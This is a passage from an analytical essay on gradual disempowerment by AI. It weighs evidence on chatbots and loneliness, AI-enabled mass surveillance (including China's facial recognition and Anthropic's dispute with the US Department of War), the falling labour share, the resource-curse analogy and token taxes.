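Ordinary chatbot use may matter more, because far more people do it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD, and the difference was still there two weeks after the experiment. They also saw more people in person. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

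Some of them said they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe or project ideas. Others noticed no change in their social lives. The result calls for some caution because a fifth of participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group, and about a fifth of those who finished the two-week version had broken the rules.

If the finding holds up, the loss it describes can happen without an engagement target. An honest assistant that answered one question and then told its user to go outside would still have replaced a conversation with a neighbour. This is closer to gradual disempowerment than to attention capture, because each person saves some time but people stop needing each other for small things.

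### Who pays for the conversation?

Chatbots differ from feeds in another way. Showing someone one more post costs almost nothing, but a chatbot needs costly computing power for every reply. The effect on incentives depends on how the company charges. Suppose that each hour of conversation costs it 20 cents. One version of the product costs the user $20 a month, and another is free but earns 30 cents an hour from advertisements:

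| Hours of use a month | Profit from a subscriber | Profit from a user who sees advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $18 | $1 |
| 60 | $8 | $6 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A company that charges a flat subscription, like a gym, benefits when customers renew but use the product sparingly. A company funded by advertising gains from every extra hour of use, provided that the advertisements earn more than the conversation costs. Moving from subscriptions to advertising would therefore give chatbot companies the same reason to prolong use that social media companies have. It would also give them a reason to influence the chatbot's advice, since an advertiser will pay more for a recommendation than for a banner next to one.

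Subscriptions give companies less reason to fill people's time, but they still reward flattery, because people may cancel a chatbot that keeps disagreeing with them. They also reward emotional attachment, since a user who thinks of the product as a friend is unlikely to cancel.

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. It was spending far more on running its chatbots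 than it earned.

The failure of one company is poor evidence about either the harm or the remedy. A bankruptcy court does not decide whether a chatbot caused a death, and a popular product can lose money whether or not it is good for people. The filing also did not close the service. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company wrote that the platform was still running and that it hoped to sell it to a buyer who would keep it open, but would otherwise wind it down. A buyer seeking a profit would need to earn more from users, or spend less on running the platform, than the company did.

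### Harm, habit and self-direction

The experiments suggest that social media does modest harm on average, and probably more to some users. They are much weaker evidence that people in general have lost the ability to direct their own lives. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study that linked young people's well-being more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

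Many people use social media more than they would like. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and the economist Lena Song tested temporary payments for using social media less and a tool that let people limit their own future screen time. People continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use was partly habit. The limits also reduced use substantially, which suggests that people had wanted to cut down but had trouble doing so unaided. Using a model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use.

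That is a large share, but the same experiment shows that fairly simple help can work. Most people who want to cut down don't want to leave altogether. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* points out that a student might want to stop scrolling through the newsfeed during exams but still post in a university group. However, the company controls the design and earns more from the scrolling. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who felt their use was a problem received 27% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. Heavy users attract more replies, so the notifications may be partly a result of the habit, but they also make it harder to break.

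People can also misjudge whether they have broken a habit. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment, participants who had given up AI for longer reported much lower use than the others, but ChatGPT records showed no significant difference between the groups.

None of this comes close to an existential catastrophe, since people can still leave, and many who do feel slightly better. But the slow scenarios involve changes across a whole society, which these experiments can't measure. Someone who gives up Instagram for six weeks still has friends who post there and politicians who campaign on it. Her neighbour may now ask a chatbot for a recipe, whether or not she uses one herself.

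## Does cheaper monitoring expand surveillance?

The records used to predict what someone will click on in a feed can also show where she goes, whom she knows and what she believes. Companies want such records so they can predict what people will do and make money from the prediction, while states want them to catch criminals, fight wars and, in some countries, keep their rulers in power.

The best-known account of the commercial motive is *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff. She argues that companies such as Google found they were gathering more data than they needed to run their services, and turned the surplus into predictions they could sell, mainly to advertisers. In her account, reliable predictions sell best, and companies can make them more reliable by pushing people to behave as predicted. Her examples include the phone game Pokémon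 Go, whose makers charged businesses to place virtual attractions at their premises so that players would walk in.

The critic Evgeny Morozov replied that Zuboff had mistaken ordinary profit-seeking for a new economic system. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow thought she had believed too many of the advertising industry's claims about its power to persuade, and that the companies' real power came from monopoly. Doctorow may well be right about persuasion, but companies will collect the records as long as advertisers pay for them, whether or not the advertisements work. States can then buy or demand those records.

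A company that monitors people for profit has no reason to collect another record if it costs more than it will earn, but a ruler who monitors them to stay in power may spend almost any amount if he expects to lose everything when he loses office.

### The cost of reading a million conversations

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) argues that AI might change how much surveillance there is. In 1900 a government that wanted to follow a dissident needed a team of people to walk behind him. By the 1950s one person could listen to many telephone lines, and by the 2000s one person at a desk could track almost anyone. Phones, cameras and websites can now record nearly everything people do, but surveillance is still limited by the expense of paying people to interpret the recordings. Carlini expects language models to remove that limit.

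A rough calculation shows the size of the change. Suppose a government or company wants to check a million conversations of 1,000 words each. A person earning $20 an hour takes five minutes to read one and write a note. A model reads 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, including its instructions, and writes a 50-token verdict. Assume that a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written, and that a large one costs $5 and $25, roughly in line with 2025 list prices.

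| Reader | Cost of a million conversations | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1,670,000 | $1.67 |
| Large model | $8,750 | 0.9 cents |
| Small model | $170 | 0.02 cents |

The human readers would need about 83,000 hours, or a year's work from more than 40 people. The cost figures for the models are probably too high for late 2026, because equally good models have tended to get cheaper. Carlini estimated that the price fell a hundredfold over the three years to 2025.

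If reading a conversation cost $1.67, a government would read only the messages of people it already suspected. If the cost fell to a fiftieth of a cent, it could read everyone's messages and then decide whom to suspect. Similarly, a company that earns one extra cent from advertisements for each conversation it reads would lose money by hiring people to read them, but would profit from using either model.

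Checking for the model's mistakes offsets some of the savings. Suppose that 100 of the million conversations are about a real crime, and that the small model catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Paying people to check the flags would cost about $17,000, a hundred times as much as the model. A state that cares about false accusations therefore still needs a lot of human review. Carlini doubts that every state will care, and mentions a father whom Google reported to the police after its software misread photographs he had taken of his child for a doctor.

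He also points out that a person doing this work may find it wrong and either refuse to continue or tell a newspaper. He expects a model to do neither. Most people break some minor law nearly every day, for example by driving slightly too fast. A government that could detect every offence could punish all of them, or only those its critics commit.

### Private facts from ordinary text

Models can also work out things that people never state. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked models to guess traits such as age, income, occupation and home town from the posts of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of them right with its first guess. In one example, a writer complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and the model guessed Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual manoeuvre. Removing names and other obvious clues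 with standard software gave only limited protection.

The researchers did not know the true answers, so they compared the models' guesses with those of people who had studied the same profiles. The test therefore could not show that models could infer things no person could. But the researchers estimated that the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times faster. This is enough for the cost argument, which requires only that models match a competent investigator at lower cost.

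### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

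It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Areas with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. Because the weather affects whether people go out to protest, the study instead compared how much unrest followed favourable weather in areas where the police had bought different amounts of AI.

An extra standard deviation of police facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, as the cost argument predicts, since footage is of little use until someone or something can search it. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run areas having more technology and less unrest.

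The main estimate is not very precise, and its simplest version is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The police chose where to buy the technology, so some hidden difference between areas could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

Police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers and put a larger share of recruits in desk jobs. They also bought more cameras after unrest. Cheaper monitoring therefore replaced some human work and also expanded surveillance.

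The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts. Within two years of its first contract from police in a recently troubled area, a company had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of nearly half, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on political control can therefore help companies develop products that shops and foreign governments will buy.

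Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import China's surveillance AI, especially after unrest at home. They found no such pattern in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technologies from China. The surveillance AI imports coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may have contributed to that decline, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would also want to buy it.

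### Why surveillance could be hard to reverse

Surveillance differs from other slow harms, such as river pollution, because its opponents have to organise while the authorities watch them. It can therefore weaken the opposition that might otherwise end it. At the extreme, it could help to make a totalitarian regime permanent, and so turn a bad government into an existential catastrophe.

Surveillance can deter people without catching them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then dropped abruptly. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google users in 11 countries became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.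 Researchers call this a chilling effect. Neither study could rule out every other reason people's interests might have changed that summer, and avoiding a Wikipedia page is a much smaller change in behaviour than withdrawing from politics.

But small changes in courage can have large effects on a crowd. In a 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever anyone else does, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 riot. If the second person were slightly more cautious and waited for two others instead of one, the first would riot alone. The same logic applies to a peaceful protest, and a government that frightened or detained a few early joiners might never face the rest.

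Real crowds are less predictable, and one unusually brave person could set off a protest that the police did not expect. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite heavy surveillance, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the cost to the economy probably mattered too. In the *AI-tocracy* data, facial recognition reduced unrest but did not end it. The evidence supports the claim that surveillance makes resistance harder, but no study has shown that it can make a government permanent.

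### When a supplier refuses

Carlini expected that a model would never refuse to spy on people, but in 2026 a company refused to let its model be used for mass surveillance of Americans. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a version of Anthropic's model Claude under terms that ruled out both this use and lethal autonomous warfare. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to everything except those two uses.

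Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Carlini's cost argument applies to this gap in the law.

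Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. The two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance". Combining records that anyone can buy may be lawful, and officials might not call it surveillance.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. The judge who first heard Anthropic's challenge in California wrote in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the policy question was not for her court to answer. The case is good evidence about who sets limits on military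 AI, but it reveals little about how much the Department watches Americans or wants to.

The courts have since disagreed, partly because the Department relied on two different laws. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August the California court set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought the company's motives irrelevant, because the law covered any supplier that could restrict how its product worked. The dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the government's terms or be labelled a security threat. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse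 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

By September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It had already made an agreement with OpenAI, which critics said left room for domestic surveillance. OpenAI then negotiated an addition that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government has bought, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement.

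On paper, the Department accepted from OpenAI many of the limits on surveillance that it had punished Anthropic for demanding, but the wording leaves gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the question of what a ban on "intentional" surveillance means for Americans whose records appear in large datasets collected for other purposes. OpenAI runs its own safety software on the system and could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but the public has few ways to check.

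A supplier's refusal also protects people differently from refusal by staff. A government that needs thousands of people to read messages has to worry that any of them might refuse on grounds of conscience, whereas one that needs a model has to satisfy only one company, and can look for another if that fails. EFF, a digital rights organisation, supported Anthropic in court but objected that Americans' privacy should not depend on the whims of private companies, and blamed Congress for failing to pass safeguards.

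### What the law allows

American law restricts the government's power to demand personal data more than its power to buy it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But the country has no general federal privacy law, so data brokers can collect similar information from apps and sell it, including to the government. Some cities have added stricter limits, such as San Francisco, which in 2019 banned its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

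The European Union has stricter rules for companies, which need a legal basis to handle any personal data. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned anyone from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. It also forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as looking for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. But it does not cover systems used only for national security, where governments may be most tempted to watch political opponents.

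China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also gives people rights against companies that misuse their data, and rules in force since June 2025 stop businesses from insisting on a face scan when another way of checking identity would do. However, the 2021 law allows cameras in public places for public security, and a 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to help the state's intelligence services. The privacy rules therefore offer protesters little protection from the police.

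Courts can sometimes reverse surveillance that governments have already introduced, though this works best where the government still obeys its judges. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. Police had apparently used facial recognition to find him. But Russia had already left the court's system, so the ruling did little to restrain its police.

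Encryption doesn't depend on a government's goodwill in the same way. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp has used by default since 2016, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. A model cannot cheaply read a million conversations if the company carrying them has only scrambled text. The authorities can still break into individual phones, but doing so one at a time brings back much of the old cost. They can also often learn who contacted whom and when.

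Governments can also put pressure on encryption. In 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for stored data after the government reportedly demanded access. Encryption protects people less when they confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, because the company's computers normally have to read a message to answer it.

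## Does automation concentrate income and power?

Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. If machines reduced the need for workers in most other jobs too, less of a country's income would go to wages and more to the machines' owners. People with little property might then lose influence as well as money, because employers and governments would need them less. Researchers can partly test the claim about income with official statistics. The claim about power is more speculative, and the closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

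### How a machine changes the wage share

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treat production as a set of tasks. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The money that paid wages for that task then goes to the machine's owner or, through lower prices, to customers. Two effects can offset this loss for workers. Cheaper production leaves people with more to spend, some of it on things that workers still make. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, as when computers created work for programmers.

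Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and buyers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so wages are 60% of income. Machines then take over ten more, and the wage share drops to 50%. Total wages stay the same only if output rises by 20%, since half of 120 is 60. If the machines do the ten tasks k times more cheaply than people did, buyers get k times as much of each, and total output becomes:

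100 × k^0.1

| Machine's cost compared with a person's | Output | Total wages at a 50% share | Total wages if new tasks restore a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 102 | 51 | 61 |
| 50% | 107 | 54 | 64 |
| 16% | 120 | 60 | 72 |
| 10% | 126 | 63 | 76 |

These figures leave out anything the displaced workers produce in other jobs, which would reduce the losses. Even so, workers lose most from a machine that is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so", and supermarket self-checkout is an example. A machine that costs a tenth as much as a person raises total wages even though the wage share falls, but it also encourages firms to look for more tasks to automate.

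To restore their 60% share, people would need 25 new tasks, giving them 75 out of 125. New tasks can take a long time to appear. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite "Engels' pause" in Britain, when real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 although output per worker grew rapidly. New factory jobs eventually appeared, but the stagnation lasted about 40 years, which is most of a working life.

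Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2017 that the winners from AI could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but that without compensation workers could end up poorer. Workers fare worse if machines can also do any new tasks that arise, because employers then have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs.

### Half of all income

Employee pay, including benefits, came to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country. The annual figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*:

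| Year | Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2020 | 54.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |

If 2026 as a whole ends below 50%, it will be the first year to do so since 1929. Revisions could still change that. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has cut its figure for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%, and an upward revision of that size would lift the latest quarter back above 50%.

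Most of the decline came before AI could have caused it. The share fell by 6.7 percentage points between 1970 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. The share has since fallen by another 2.1 points, or about half a point a year. That is much faster than the long-run average but slower than the fall between 2020 and 2022.

A second official measure of the labour share, which defines labour income differently, has also reached a record low. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026).

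GDN Online (2026) lists older explanations for the trend alongside automation, including weaker trade unions and the movement of well-paid factory work abroad. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic with earlier falls and found that they looked alike (Liberty Street Economics, *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, 2026). One of them, Richard Audoly, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, we would expect the industries that use it most to stand out. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), thinks that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

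Workers' pay can rise while their share of income falls, if total income grows fast enough. Total income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation in the third quarter, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But GDN Online reports that real weekly earnings barely changed in the first half of the year, so most of the growth seems to have gone to something other than workers' pay.

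### The jobs that nobody advertised

Figures for the whole economy could hide an effect on particular jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were failing to hire rather than laying workers off.

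The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million there would be if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. Anything that has slowed white-collar hiring since 2019 widens the gap, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. They also looked at the entry-level share of job advertisements. In industries with widespread AI use, this share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, but it was virtually unchanged across the broader economy. This comparison is more informative because interest rates affect every industry. The hiring boom could still distort it if companies in the industries with widespread AI use hired unusually many beginners during the boom, since that would inflate the average.

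The best-known study of young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. Using payroll records, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. This fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners learn from books more easily than what experienced staff learn on the job.

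Other researchers have found little effect on employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours, even among regular chatbot users. Its data end in 2024, before agents were in wide use. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, studied 321 American occupations up to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment where people used AI most, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023. The slowdown was largest among low-paid workers, and part of it could be the end of the unusually large rises they had received during the pandemic's labour shortages.

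The studies conflict less than they seem to. If 8% of the people in an occupation are under 26, a 16% fall among them cuts total employment by only 1.3%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. Employers may also keep a junior post but change what it requires. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’* that the accounting firm PwC found AI was turning entry-level jobs into jobs that beginners could not get.

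*Workforce in motion*, by the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), forecasts that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the job market, whereas about 60% of the growing employment could be in the best-paid two-fifths. The forecast assumes that people will remain better than machines at the new jobs, which people who expect superintelligence deny.

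### Countries that do not need their workers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if the wage share kept falling, most people would lose power as well as income. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Rulers also have to worry about being voted out or overthrown. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have no financial reason to build schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

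An earlier essay that became part of the series, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that even if people owned equal shares of everything, their work would matter less to the institutions around them, and those already in power would be harder to displace.

The loss of tax revenue would start slowly. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

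(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income, 33% when it earns half, and 9% when it earns a tenth. By this measure, a government still depends heavily on its workers even after labour's share falls by ten points.

Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries with plenty of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. A ruler with oil can pay foreign contractors to extract it and soldiers to guard it, and hardly needs anyone else. But oil does not always have this result. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from their resources, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. In Oman,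 child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion and used public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have the same effect with advanced AI, since surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition partly supports them, since the technology reduced unrest but did not end it.

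Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the world's most prosperous. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when a state's revenues look more like those of resource-rich countries than the rich-country average, in which company taxes make up 11.5% of revenue. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Their proposed warning sign would therefore not distinguish between these two countries, despite their very different fortunes.

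Norway had an honest civil service and a stable democracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. They read this as a warning, because few countries are as well governed as Norway. It also gives some hope for the United States and Europe. *AI risk and the resource curse* therefore expresses more concern about less democratic countries.

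Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with authoritarian government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past, as far back as 1800, and found no general effect. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on rulers controlling the money directly. AI revenue currently goes to private companies, so a government would have to tax or seize it before it could have the same effect.

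Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, since a state can evidently serve people whose labour it doesn't need. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. But younger workers pay for those pensions, and no democracy has tried to support nearly everyone this way.

The comparison with oil may understate the danger. Oil states still need people to run ministries and command troops, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI to replace even them. Oil also runs out, which has pushed Saudi Arabia to develop other industries and give women more freedom. AI would not run out, so rulers who relied on it would not face the same pressure.

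### Who would own the machines

Wealth is already very unequal. Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez estimate that about 20 Americans have fortunes equal to 12% of the country's annual output, according to NJFAC's *Falling wages, surging wealth* (2026). The equivalent group in the late nineteenth century had about 3%. Economists using other methods get somewhat different numbers, and the comparison does not show how much of the increase is due to AI.

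AI companies and their equipment are also concentrated in a few countries. Irwin and colleagues point out that nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and that most countries have to rent advanced chips from a handful of rich countries. A country where AI replaced many workers might therefore lose the taxes on their wages while the profits went abroad.

Drago and Laine expect the leading laboratories to collect a payment whenever anyone in the economy uses AI in place of a worker. That requires the laboratories to keep their prices high. Oil producers can do this by agreeing to pump less, but AI companies have so far undercut one another, and Carlini estimated that prices fell a hundredfold over three years. If that continues, more of the gains will go to customers and to the owners of things that stay scarce, such as land and power stations. There might be more of these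 owners than there are shareholders in a few laboratories, but cheap AI would not help workers who own no such assets.

### Taxing tokens

Most governments tax wages more heavily than machines, which gives firms an extra reason to automate. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of the text a model processes and generates. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so Greece or Argentina could raise money from a model running on computers in the United States.

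The tax would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses might discourage investment. But a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no tax on it, which badly weakens the tax as a remedy for automation.

Even without that exemption, the tax might raise very little. Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year and pays $12,000 in tax, and her firm replaces her with $1,000 worth of tokens a year. A 10% token tax would raise $100, and replacing the lost revenue would take a rate of 1,200%. A tax on profits at the American federal rate of 21% would raise about $12,400 if the firm kept the whole $59,000 saving, but much less if competitors forced it to pass the saving on to customers. The token tax makes more sense for countries that cannot tax AI companies' profits because the companies report them elsewhere.

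Enforcement would be difficult too. A company could under-report its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two, and that a firm running a free model on its own computers could escape all three. A tax on computation would be easier to audit, but a developer that halved the computing needed for a job would also halve the tax on that job.

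The countries with the largest AI companies could also object. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries, such as the European Union, could resist that pressure better than a single country.

### Owning a share

A public fund that owned part of the AI industry would deal with income more directly, since citizens would gain when profits replaced wages. Norway spends about 3% of its oil fund in a typical year, or roughly $9,000 a person. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $100 trillion, more than three times the country's annual output. Norway built its fund over decades from oil and gas the state already controlled, whereas a government that wanted shares in AI companies would have to buy them, collect them as a tax or demand them in return for something.

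A dividend also leaves people dependent on whoever pays it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. The payment is very popular, but in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of it. Alaskans could vote him out, and he gave up his campaign for re-election two years later. But they could not strike over the dividend as workers can over a wage cut, because they do no work in exchange for it.

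Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would rather keep people in work. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend some of the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that employers have to compete for staff. This would protect workers' bargaining power as well as their income, because they could refuse bad terms if they had another offer. But the government would pay for many of these jobs, so they would last only as long as voters could force it to keep funding them.

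Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They suggest that the tax should take effect only once AI profits reach "transformative levels", to avoid discouraging innovation. By then AI companies would have far more money to spend on lobbying, but they would have to get an existing law repealed, which is usually harder than blocking a new one.

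## Would societies notice and correct a slow loss of control?

Voters can tax AI companies or set up a public fund only if they see the need while they still have the power to act. The gradual account predicts they will see it too late or not at all. This prediction is the most disputed part of the account, because people who are losing out usually complain.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, count only positive feedback, in which a process's effects strengthen it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and starts to howl. He says they leave out negative feedback, in which the effects hold the process back, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In their scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next one easier,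 and hardly anybody organises to stop it.

His evidence is mostly historical. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Activists have held hunger strikes against AI development, and others have tried to poison the data that models learn from. AI also threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

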